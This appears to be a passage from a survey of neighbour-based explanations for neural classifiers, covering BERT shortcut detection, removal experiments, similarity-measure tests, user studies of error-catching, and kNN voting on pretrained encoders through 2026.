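Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, had more success on the same kind of sentence pairs. They took BERT and RoBERTa, two language models already trained on large amounts of text, and trained them further on the task. The models predicted with softmax, and the researchers looked up neighbours in the last layer. The neighbours therefore usually supplemented the prediction, but in one part of the study the researchers used them to replace the model's answer when its confidence was low.

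In one pair, the first sentence describes men in white and orange shirts jumping into the air, and the second sentence says that a man's feet are not touching the ground. The first implies the second, but BERT answered "contradiction". The four nearest training examples all mentioned colours and had the label "contradiction". This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradictions. LIME also gave the colour words a high weight.

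The researchers then trained BERT on a larger set, to which others had added edited sentence pairs to remove such shortcuts. BERT now got the jumping men right but some other pairs wrong. For one of these, the four nearest examples all contained the word "not", and three of them were labelled "contradiction". "Not" appeared in about 37 percent of the original training pairs and 60 percent of the enlarged set. BERT's accuracy on pairs that contained a negation but were labelled "entailment" was 10 percent lower with the enlarged set. This is stronger evidence than the cropped photograph in the basketball case, because the neighbours led the researchers to a real fault that they could confirm without relying on neighbours.

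It is not clear why neighbours were readable here but not in the experiments by Wallace and colleagues. BERT learns richer representations than the earlier study's networks, which may have made the neighbours more similar in meaning. Rajani and colleagues also chose their examples from misclassified pairs with visible patterns, and don't report how often a set of neighbours shows no pattern.

They did measure how well neighbours reveal labelling errors, which Papernot and McDaniel had only illustrated. They gave 10 percent of the 1,666 training pairs a wrong label. They compared BERT's answer for each validation example with the label of its nearest training example, and flagged the training example if the two differed. Of the flagged examples, 84 percent had a wrong label, and the method found 73 percent of all the wrong labels. Checking the examples with the highest training loss would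 have meant going through about 65 percent of the training data to find as many.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

A training example can also influence a prediction by shaping the network's parameters. The votes in DkNN and the weights a DWAC gives to training examples don't measure this influence. To measure it, one has to remove examples, retrain the network, and see how the prediction changes.

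Rajani and colleagues removed the 10 percent of training examples that came up most often as neighbours and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent after removing the same number of random examples. When they removed 30 percent, performance fell by a further 6 percent, compared with 4 percent for random removal. They conclude that a model's prediction for an example is highly correlated with that example's neighbours in the training set.

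That conclusion is too strong. The experiment shows that frequently retrieved examples, as a group, are useful to the model, but not that the prediction for one input depends on that input's own neighbours.

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether a test image's nearest training images are responsible for the network's prediction. For each of 500 test images, they removed the nearest 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 training images and trained a new network from scratch. If the neighbours were responsible, removing more of them should change more predictions.

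| Neighbours removed | Answers that changed, MNIST (%) | Answers that changed, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 23.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 22.8 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 19.5 |

The number of neighbours removed made no difference. On CIFAR-10, the loss on the test image fell in about 70 percent of cases, although removing its nearest neighbours should have made the image harder to classify. Most of the changes are therefore probably due to random differences between training runs. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report a control in which they removed random images or none, so it is unclear how much removing the neighbours contributed, if anything.

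They also tried influence functions, which are designed to estimate how much the loss on a test input would change without a given training example. The results on CIFAR-10 were about the same, with 19 to 23 percent of answers changing. This test was weaker because they searched for influential examples among only 1,000 training images and retrained only the last layer.

The two removal experiments are broadly compatible. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a network trained without 20 pictures of brown horses can learn the same features from the others. Rajani and colleagues, by contrast, removed at least 166 of only 1,666 examples. As with CIFAR-10, a DWAC retrained without some examples might make almost the same prediction from those that remain.

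### Three minimum requirements

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of choosing the most similar training example. They proposed three tests that any reasonable choice should pass:

- In the *model randomisation test*, they rank the training examples by similarity to an input, once with a trained network and once with a network whose weights are random. The rankings should be very different. If they aren't, the explanation hardly depends on what the network has learned.
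- In the *identical class test*, the most similar example should belong to the class that the network predicted.
- In the *identical subclass test*, they merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a network to tell these apart. If a cat is the input and "cat" and "frog" are in the same large class, the most similar example should still be a cat.

The tests covered six datasets of images, text and tabular data. The table gives the average success rates of some of the measures on the last two tests.

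| Measure of similarity | Model randomisation | Same class (%) | Same subclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance between raw inputs | failed | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| distance in the last hidden layer | passed | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| cosine in the last hidden layer | passed | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| distance over all hidden layers | failed | 84.8 | 69.1 |
| cosine over all hidden layers | failed | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| influence function | passed | 37.2 | 30.9 |
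| cosine of gradients | passed | 99.6 | 75.3 |

None of these measures is exactly DkNN or DWAC, but some are similar. The measure that uses all the layers, as DkNN does, failed the randomisation test because on some datasets, including MNIST, its rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation above 0.7. This is probably because the early layers of an untrained network still keep similar inputs close together. DkNN may therefore choose some neighbours because the pictures are alike, rather than because of what the network has learned. However, DkNN searches each layer separately, whereas Hanawa and colleagues joined the layers into one long list of numbers, in which large layers can dominate.

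A DWAC measures distance in the final embedding, which corresponds most closely to the second row. The measure in that row passed the randomisation test but was no better than raw inputs at finding an example of the same subclass, probably because a network trained to separate only two large classes does not need to keep cats apart from frogs in its last layer. A DWAC trains its embedding differently, so it might do better or worse.

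The influence function did badly because a few unusual training examples have very large gradients. It selected these examples repeatedly, whatever the input.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the measure in the last row, the cosine of gradients. It treats two examples as similar if they would push the network's weights in the same direction during training. For a linear classifier with softmax, the measure has a simple form:

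$$R(z, z') = \cos(r, r') \, \cos(x, x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, and $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities minus the label, where the label is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For the test input, the label is the network's own prediction. Suppose the network gives a new picture probabilities of 0.8 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". Then $r$ is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). For a training picture of a dog with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, $r'$ is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), and the cosine between $r$ and $r'$ is −0.5. The dog picture therefore has a negative score even if its features are identical to those of the new picture, and a cat picture that looks rather different will rank above it.

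The measure therefore passes the identical class test largely because its calculation uses the label. A search limited to the predicted class would score 100 percent for the same reason.

This makes it doubtful that passing the identical class test is desirable. Hanawa and colleagues argue that an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" seems wrong to users, and that people tend to abandon an algorithm once they think it has made a mistake, even if its predictions are accurate. That concern is fair when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, the user needs to see the dog. DkNN gives a prediction lower credibility when its neighbours have other labels, and a measure that leaves out those neighbours also removes the warning they provide.

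Both class tests are still used as a basic check, for example in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024). The tests involve no human participants, so they can't show whether people would find the examples helpful.

### Whether people catch the classifier's errors

Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey in which people had more confidence in predictions explained by a similar case than in those explained by a list of contributing features. Greater confidence is an advantage only if the predictions are correct. A useful explanation should help people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. If people accept more correct predictions but reject fewer wrong ones, the explanation may simply be making them agree more.

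Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured both rates. They recruited 320 people online, showed each of them 30 images with a ResNet's label and confidence score, and asked whether each label was correct. One group saw nothing else, three groups also saw different kinds of heat map, and one group also saw the three nearest training images. The images came from ImageNet or from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

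The network predicted with softmax, and the three neighbours always came from the class it had predicted. The study therefore tested an explanation that looks like those of DkNN and DWAC, but did not test either method. The table shows the results for unaltered photographs. GradCAM is a common type of heat map.

| Photographs | Explanation | Correct labels accepted (%) | Wrong labels rejected (%) |
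|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 85.6 | 60.8 |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 89.1 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet | three neighbours | 89.3 | 63.3 |
| Dogs | none | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Dogs | GradCAM | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Dogs | three neighbours | 79.6 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, seeing the neighbours helped people a little, both when the network's label was right and when it was wrong. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The lorikeets among the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, so users could see that the label was wrong. Across all the ImageNet images, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the network, people shown neighbours were right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for people given no explanation and 72.6 percent for those shown GradCAM. The difference from GradCAM was statistically significant.

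With dogs, the neighbours mostly made people agree with the network. People shown neighbours accepted 73 percent of all labels instead of 67 percent, and caught only a third of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one. A layperson who sees three dogs that look just like the one in the photograph has no reason to doubt the label. Over all the dog images, including altered ones, people shown neighbours were right 57.2 percent of the time and people given no explanation were right 61.7 percent of the time, also a significant difference.

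Whether this is harmful depends on how often the network is right. Showing people neighbours for the dog photographs raised their acceptance of correct labels by 4.4 points and lowered their rejection of wrong ones by 8.7 points. If these effects were the same everywhere, neighbours would improve people's overall accuracy whenever the network was right more than about two times in three. The ResNet was right on about 77 percent of the dog photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the results to the original mix of easy and hard photographs, people with neighbours reached 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 81.1 percent for a simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence. Much of people's accuracy probably came from agreeing with a network that was usually right, which would not help someone whose job was to find the network's mistakes.

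The study also included 11 machine-learning researchers, who judged ImageNet pictures. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the five who saw GradCAM. These groups are too small to prove much, and none of the researchers worked without an explanation.

Another result casts doubt on judging explanations by computation alone. Three standard automatic scores for heat maps had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the accuracy of people who used the heat maps. The tests of Hanawa and colleagues may be better or worse guides than these scores, but passing them does not guarantee that an explanation will help a user.

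### A vote that people could see

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) includes a classifier closer to the hybrids of 2018. It finds the 20 nearest training images in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet and predicts their most common label. The neighbours decide the prediction, as in DkNN, but the vote uses only one layer and there is no credibility score. Users saw up to five of the neighbours, again only from the predicted class, with that class's share of the vote as a confidence score.

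The researchers compared this classifier with an ordinary ResNet that gave no explanation and with two classifiers that match parts of images. CHM-Corr, the more successful of these two on birds, starts with the 50 nearest training images. It finds the five best-matching pairs of patches between the input and each image, such as the two birds' heads, and reranks the images by these matches. It then chooses the class by a vote among the top 20. Users saw five images with boxes around the matching patches.

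About 60 people used each classifier on ImageNet and another 60 on a collection of 200 bird species. Half of the labels they judged were wrong. These are the results for birds (the acceptance rate for the neighbour vote follows from the other two numbers in its row):

| Classifier | Explanation | Correct labels accepted (%) | Wrong labels rejected (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
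| ResNet | none | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 |
| neighbour vote | five neighbours | 96.3 | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| CHM-Corr | five neighbours with matching patches | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 |

The results for the neighbour vote follow the same pattern as those for dogs. The neighbours had determined the prediction, so they explained it faithfully, but they were not useful for finding mistakes. People who saw them accepted nearly every prediction, including two thirds of the wrong ones. In one case, all four people who saw the neighbours accepted a wrong species, while all three who used CHM-Corr rejected it.

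Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Each group judged the predictions of a different classifier on different images, so some groups may have had easier mistakes to spot. The confidence scores also differed, since 18 votes out of 20 appear as 90 percent while softmax might give the same image 60 percent. The high scores, rather than the pictures, may have persuaded people.

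A second comparison avoids these problems. Two further groups saw the same explanations as the users of the patch-matching classifiers, but without the boxes. For CHM-Corr on birds, users' accuracy was 69.7 percent with the boxes and 65.7 percent without them, a significant difference. Unlike a plain list of neighbours, the boxes show users which parts of the pictures the classifier compared, so users could reject a label if the classifier had matched a patch of background. The boxes don't explain why the network treats two patches as similar.

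On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. People without any explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the neighbour vote. Most people can recognise a toaster or a hen without help, so an explanation helps them less.

### Where the studies disagree

Showing people neighbours helped on ImageNet in the 2021 study but seemed to hurt in the 2022 study. The 2021 result is better evidence about the effect of showing neighbours, because all the groups judged the same network's predictions, but those neighbours played no part in the predictions. The two studies had similar results on the harder tasks, where people who saw neighbours rejected 33 percent of the errors for both dogs and birds, while people who saw no explanation rejected about 41 or 42 percent.

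*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) is more favourable to examples. It compares them with explanations that show each feature's influence, and finds that examples were generally better at helping people rely on the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. It gives two main reasons. Examples interfered less with people's own judgement of the answer, because people could think about similar cases in their usual way without working out how much each feature mattered. Examples also helped people notice when the AI was unreliable, especially when its predictions for both examples were wrong.

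The last point may explain much of the disagreement. Users in this study could learn that the AI had failed on similar cases. In the two image studies, users saw only neighbours with the predicted label, so none contradicted the prediction. Someone who sees five pictures of the same species will draw a different conclusion from someone who learns that nine of the 20 votes went to other species.

DkNN and DWAC both have this information, and the mixture of topics in DWAC's Stack Overflow example shows how it could make a reader suspicious. A simple test would have two groups judge the same predictions, one shown neighbours from the predicted class only and the other shown the nearest examples regardless of label. If the second group caught more errors, the problem would be how the image studies displayed the neighbours. If it didn't, the problem would more likely be that laypeople can't tell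 similar dogs and birds apart, which changing the selection of neighbours would not solve.

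## Neighbour-based prediction on large pretrained networks, 2020 to 2026

In the hybrids of 2018, the network learned from the same labelled examples that later served as neighbours. Since then, companies have released large encoders, which are networks trained on huge general collections to turn images or text into embeddings. DinoV2 learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP from images paired with captions. Without training anything, users can run their own labelled examples through such an encoder, store the embeddings with their labels, and let the nearest ones vote on the label of each new input. *LeJEPA* (2025), which proposes a method for training encoders, describes this kind of vote as a standard way to evaluate them.

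In a neighbour-based classifier built on a pretrained network, the transparent part is only a list of examples, so it is easy to change. The network itself is opaque and has grown much larger, and most users neither trained it nor know exactly what data it learned from.

### Choosing which examples take part

The Nadaraya-Watson head of Wang and Sabuncu (a "head" is the last part of a network) is an early step in this direction. It has almost the same form as a DWAC, but its weights depend on the distance instead of the squared distance, so they fall more slowly with distance. An example at distance 3 has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in a DWAC.

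The main change is that the examples consulted no longer have to be the minibatch or the whole training set. In most of the experiments, the network learned to classify each image from its own random set of ten others. At prediction time, Wang and Sabuncu compared four choices:

- all the training images
- a few random images from each class
- a few cluster centres per class, each of which is the average embedding of a group of similar images
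- the real images closest to those centres

The table compares two of these choices with an ordinary last layer, each on a ResNet-18. Figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Images | Error, ordinary | Error, all images | Error, one centre per class | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 bird species | 49.8 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 20.2 | 3.3 |
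| 120 dog breeds | 37.4 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 47.0 | 43.0 | 42.9 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| 100 kinds of aircraft | 49.4 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 24.6 | 9.2 |

A single centre per class does as well as thousands of images. Replacing each centre with the real image closest to it gives users an example to look at and raises the error by at most 1.2 points.

Most of the Nadaraya-Watson head's advantage in calibration disappears when the ordinary network is corrected with temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts one number after training. This reduces the ordinary network's calibration error to between 2.2 and 4.4 percent on the last four datasets. The head is then slightly better calibrated on three of them and slightly worse on aircraft. The error rates are high because the networks started from random weights and had little training data (only 2,040 images for flowers).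 The head's advantage in accuracy may shrink with a pretrained network.

Wang and Sabuncu suggest predicting from cluster centres for speed and switching to the full training set to examine puzzling cases. But the classifier that uses the full set differs slightly from the one that made the prediction, so its explanation is open to some of the same doubt as post-hoc explanations.

Wang and Sabuncu also rank examples by how much removing each one would raise the loss. In one case, the network mistook a Barberton daisy for a sunflower. The images with the largest weights were sunflowers of similar colour and shape, while the images ranked most helpful were daisies in other colours. The ranking requires the correct label, so it is useful for finding faults but not for explaining new predictions. They prove that, within each class, it gives the same information as the weights.

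*Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (2023) compares each input with examples from only one environment at a time during training, to encourage features that work in all environments.

### Five centres per class

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduces KMEx, which applies the idea of a few fixed examples to an already trained network. KMEx removes the network's last layer and groups each class's training embeddings into a few clusters, usually five. A new input gets the label of the nearest cluster centre, and users see the training image closest to that centre.

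On seven image datasets, KMEx was at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the original ResNet. For ten classes, the whole decision rule consists of 50 centres, so a person can look at all 50 pictures before the classifier makes any predictions, which isn't possible with DkNN or a DWAC. However, an unusual input may resemble none of the 50 pictures.

Gautam and colleagues also found that rival models that learn their typical examples, or prototypes, during training can leave many of them unused. In ProtoPNet, for example, 61 percent of the prototypes for MNIST were never the closest prototype to any training image. A user who studied them would be looking at pictures that have almost no effect on the model's decisions. KMEx had no unused centres, which is nearly guaranteed because each centre is the average of a group of real images.

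KMEx does not change the original network's embedding, so it keeps that network's weaknesses too. In a test that gradually replaced the least relevant pixels with noise, KMEx's pixel-level explanations were about as robust as the original network's.

### A vote over a million photographs

In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) stored the DinoV2 embeddings of all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs with their labels. To classify a new photograph, their system finds up to 100 of the nearest embeddings and adds up their weights for each label.

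The choice of weights turned out to matter. With equal votes, accuracy fell from 83.2 percent with ten neighbours to 81.4 percent with 100, because distant neighbours are less reliable and outnumber the close ones. Geirhos and colleagues therefore weight each neighbour by its rank:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2 + \text{rank}_i}$$

If the ranks start at zero, the nearest neighbour has a weight of 0.5, the tenth 0.09 and the hundredth 0.01. With this weighting, accuracy with 100 neighbours is 83.3 percent. The ten nearest neighbours have almost half of the total weight, so a short list of neighbours leaves out less of the weight than it often does with a DWAC.

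However, like DkNN's equal votes, ranks don't show how far away the neighbours are. Photographs from unfamiliar classes were further from their neighbours than ordinary photographs were, so the distances could provide a warning, but the vote doesn't use them.

| Last step, using DinoV2 embeddings | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| label of the nearest neighbour | 81.1 |
| equal votes | 83.2 |
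| votes weighted by rank | 83.6 |
| linear classifier | 86.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, shown 50 neighbours and their labels | 88.5 |

The figures for the votes are slightly too favourable because they use the number of neighbours that worked best on the test images. Even so, the vote is 2.7 points behind a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings.

The best result comes from giving the photograph and its neighbours to Gemini, a large multimodal model, and asking it for the label. Gemini was only 69.6 percent accurate without the neighbours, so they help. Replacing the vote with Gemini raises accuracy by almost five points but loses the transparency that was the reason for using the vote, because the last step is then a large neural network whose answer nobody can recompute from the 50 labels.

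A larger store also improves accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues added photographs from Google's JFT collection until the store held about a billion. According to the curve they fitted, the error is about 42 percent with a thousand examples, 22 percent with a million and 15 percent with a billion, which is still above the linear classifier's 13.7 percent. ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion parameters, labelled the added photographs. When one of these appears as a neighbour labelled "unicycle", the user is seeing another network's prediction, so the labels are no longer a transparent part of the explanation either.

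The linear classifier was more accurate than the billion-example store on four of five variants of the ImageNet test. The gap was largest on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers misclassify them, where the linear classifier scored 71.3 percent and the store 61.1 percent. The store was better on the fifth variant, which consists of sketches, scoring 68.0 percent to the linear classifier's 59.3 percent.

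### Editing the store

The vote is much easier to update than a linear classifier, which has to be retrained. Geirhos and colleagues added examples of 64 classes that don't overlap with ImageNet's. The system classified new images of these classes with 87 percent accuracy, and its accuracy on the original 1,000 classes hardly changed. In a test with 10,000 species of animals and plants, five to ten pictures of a "newly discovered" species were enough to improve recognition substantially.

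One can also look for harmful examples by classifying each training photograph from all the others and counting how often each neighbour contributes to a wrong answer. Deleting the 26,257 worst examples raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. Reducing the weight of unreliable examples instead raised accuracy from 83.6 to 84.1 percent.

Geirhos and colleagues claim that deleting an example from the store gives "perfect unlearning". The example can no longer vote, so every later prediction is the same as if it had never been stored. They acknowledge that this solves the problem only if the encoder was not trained on the example.

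In an invented example, a hospital uses a DWAC to look for fractures. A new X-ray has three close neighbours, at squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The first two show fractures and the third doesn't, so their weights are 0.905, 0.607 and 0.368 and the probability of a fracture is 0.80. The patient whose X-ray is nearest then asks the hospital to delete it. Without that X-ray, the probability falls to 0.607/(0.607 + 0.368), or 0.62.

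But the network also learned from the deleted X-ray, which may be part of the reason it places the second fracture so close to the new image. Suppose a network trained without the deleted X-ray would put the second fracture at a squared distance of 2 and leave the third neighbour where it is. The weights would be 0.135 and 0.368, and the probability of a fracture would be 0.27. Deleting the X-ray from the store therefore doesn't give the same answer as never having used it, and a user can't see the difference from the neighbours on the screen.

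Yadav and Chaudhuri's removal experiments suggest that a single example usually has much less influence than this, but larger groups can matter more, as they did in work by Rajani and colleagues. A hospital that has to delete all of one clinic's records therefore can't assume that the features would have been the same without them.

Geirhos and colleagues propose training the encoder only on public data that nobody is likely to withdraw, and keeping private examples in the store. Even then, deleting an example also requires recalculating everything derived from it. A KMEx centre is an average that includes the deleted image, and the reliability counts for other photographs include the times when the deleted one was the test case. Both are quick to recalculate.

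### Training the vote together with the network

A neighbour vote on ready-made embeddings must use the encoder's distances unchanged. In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025), Ye, Leake and colleagues instead build the vote into a neural network, called NN-kNN, and train both together. The network learns how much each feature counts towards the distance, how far each stored example's influence reaches, and how strongly the example votes.

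For a stored example $c$ at a weighted distance $D_c$ from the input, the strength of its response is

$$a_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{8}{B}\,(b_c - D_c) - 4\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $b_c$ is the example's range, which starts at a common value $B$ and changes during training. At the start of training, an input identical to the example produces a response of 0.98, one at a distance of half the range produces 0.5, and one at the edge of the range produces 0.02. The model multiplies each response by the example's voting weight and adds up the results for each class. Unlike a DWAC, it doesn't divide by the total, so the user can see when an input is far from every stored example, because all the responses are close to zero.

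On CIFAR-10, NN-kNN was 68.8 percent accurate, and an ordinary network of the same design was 68.9 percent accurate. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 86.7 and 87.5 percent. These networks are very small, and DWAC had reached 89.7 percent on CIFAR-10 in 2018. Ye and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test images levelled off, which makes all their results somewhat optimistic.

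On a frozen pretrained network, NN-kNN was less accurate than a plain nearest-neighbour vote, with 58.5 against 64.7 percent on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to features that weren't trained for comparing examples. NN-kNN also compared each input with fewer examples than the plain vote did, only 500 of the 50,000 training images.

This sampling also weakens the explanation. If the 500 images are chosen at random, the training image most similar to the input has only a one percent chance of being among them. The examples shown did produce the prediction, but the training data may contain better precedents.

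Some of the explanations for film reviews are easy to follow. For "I loved looking at this movie", the strongest response (0.47) came from "I loved this film", but the next strongest (0.17) came from a sarcastic negative review that has little in common with the input. Ye and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations with users.

### Why two examples count as similar

Card and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a DWAC can't explain why it gives an example a large weight. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) warned, with DkNN as an example, that neighbours can mislead people when the distance doesn't match human intuition. It suggested having people mark pairs of examples as similar or dissimilar and training the network to match their judgements, which could make the distances more intuitive but wouldn't explain them.

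Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, show how to trace a neighbours' vote back to individual input features. Their method starts from a simple fact about votes between two classes. With five neighbours, the class whose third-closest example is nearer to the input always wins, because it is the first to collect three votes. One can therefore replace the vote by a comparison of two squared distances. If $p$ is the third-closest example of the positive class and $n$ the third-closest of the negative class, the prediction is positive when

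$$g(x) = \lVert x - n \rVert^2 - \lVert x - p \rVert^2 = \sum_f \left[(x_f - n_f)^2 - (x_f - p_f)^2\right]$$

is above zero. The sum has one term per feature, and each term is that feature's contribution.

This would help with the cleaner in the Adult Income data whom a DWAC wrongly placed above $50,000. Suppose a vote on two rescaled features makes the same mistake. The deciding high earner differs from her by 2 in age and 0 in capital gains, and the deciding low earner by 1 in age and 6 in capital gains. Subtracting the high earner's squared differences from the low earner's gives a contribution of 1 − 4 = −3 for age and 36 − 0 = 36 for capital gains. The reader can then see, without guessing, that capital gains led to the prediction.

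The full method is less exact, because it averages over several neighbours around the deciding ones and measures contributions from a slightly different reference point. It takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. Bley and colleagues tested it by removing features in order of their supposed importance and measuring how soon the prediction changed. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, it did better than SHAP and a simpler removal method on nine of eleven datasets. The gap was widest on small X-ray images, probably because changing one pixel at a time rarely changes a vote. However, they ran SHAP with only ten random removal sequences per input, and more would have made it more accurate.

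All 11 tests used classifiers that measured distance between the inputs themselves, using table columns or pixels. On an embedding, the same sum would only attribute the prediction to the embedding's unnamed dimensions. The method shows how the distance was calculated as clearly as how the neighbours voted, but it doesn't explain the features.

One can continue back through the encoder to the pixels, as Gautam and colleagues do for KMEx with a related technique. In one photograph of a bird, the pixels that matched the nearest centre were on the head, beak and eyes, and also in part of the sky. This heat map shows a user where the similarity lies and gives reason to suspect that the network relied partly on the sky. It doesn't show whether the network matched the beak's colour, its shape or something else. Post-hoc heat maps of this kind have also helped users little in tests.

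Geirhos and colleagues took photographs that contain several objects, subtracted the nearest neighbour's embedding from each photograph's embedding, and looked up the neighbours of the remainder. With DinoV2, the first neighbours mostly showed one of the objects and the neighbours of the remainder showed another. With CLIP, the first neighbours often mixed several objects. The two encoders therefore seem to measure similarity differently, but the evidence is only a few hand-picked photographs.

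### Storage and search

Visual memory needs less space per example than DkNN because it stores only the last embedding. The larger DinoV2 model produces 1,024 numbers per image, so the embeddings for all of ImageNet take up about 5 gigabytes. DkNN needed about 15 times as much space per image, even for the small digit images in MNIST.

Searching now also takes little computation relative to running the network. An exact search through the ImageNet store takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 80 billion for DinoV2. For DkNN on MNIST, the search took about a hundred times as much computation as the network. Total computation has not fallen, but most of it now goes into the encoder.

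At a billion images, the store grows to about 4 terabytes, and an exact search would take more compute than running the encoder. Geirhos and colleagues use approximate search at that scale, as DkNN did. Fewer stored images are needed with a better encoder. The largest DinoV2 model they tested was as accurate with about 70,000 stored images as the smallest was with 1.28 million.

KMEx is at the other extreme. Fifty centres of 512 numbers each take up about 0.1 megabytes in total, and finding the nearest one takes almost no computation.

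### Where the vote keeps up with a trained last layer

The table compares each method with a trained last layer on the same kind of features. KMEx uses the nearest centre, and the other methods use a plain or weighted vote of neighbours.

| Study | Features | Task | Vote or nearest centre (%) | Trained last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | ResNet trained on the task | STL-10 photographs, 10 classes | 91.9 | 91.8 |
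| Gautam and colleagues | ResNet trained on the task | CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | small network trained on the task | CIFAR-10 | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| Ye and colleagues | small network trained on the task | house numbers | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| Ye and colleagues | text network trained on the task | film reviews, 2 classes | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | text network trained on the task | film reviews, 5 classes | 35.2 | 37.6 |
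| Geirhos and colleagues | DinoV2, general-purpose | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 83.6 | 86.3 |

The neighbour vote is about as accurate as a linear classifier when training has already separated the classes well, but it tends to be less accurate when the features are weak or come from a general-purpose encoder. A likely reason is that a linear classifier can learn which of the 1,024 numbers matter for the task and ignore the rest, while a plain distance includes them all. If only 50 of the numbers help to tell two dog breeds apart, the other 974 still affect which dogs count as neighbours.

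Work from 2026 applies a neighbour vote and a linear classifier to many kinds of data, mostly to measure the quality of an encoder rather than to explain its predictions. *The NCS-Model* (2026), an encoder for seismic surveys of the seabed, uses the vote to test the local structure of the embedding and the linear classifier to check whether the models keep the same ranking. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) and *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a testing tool, apply both to satellite and other geographic data. The first uses 20 neighbours and cosine similarity, and the second uses five neighbours and straight-line distance. *Masked Swingers* (2026) tries up to 1,000 neighbours and picks the best setting on the evaluation images themselves. This is a fair way to rank encoders because each is treated the same, but it overstates how well a vote would do on new data. Because papers choose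 their settings differently, their accuracies are hard to compare.

The way an encoder is trained can affect the neighbours' vote more than it affects a linear classifier. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) changes the training objective to shape where embeddings lie relative to their close neighbours. On three encoders for small images, its largest improvement on ImageNet was in the accuracy of the neighbours' vote. An encoder's developers may therefore change which examples users see as precedents without changing the stored examples or the voting rule.

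General-purpose embeddings also have limits that changing the final prediction step cannot fix. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) tested neighbour votes on 218 signs of the ancient Mesopotamian script. With ten neighbours, accuracy was 7.8 percent for an encoder trained on ordinary photographs and 16.3 percent for one trained on cuneiform.

The problem is more serious in medical imaging. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tests linear classifiers on embeddings from general encoders and concludes that the embeddings lose information about small lesions. A vote among nearest neighbours is unlikely to recover what a trained linear classifier can't find. The neighbours shown to a doctor would still be real X-rays with correct labels, but they might resemble the patient's X-ray in everything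 except the lesion.
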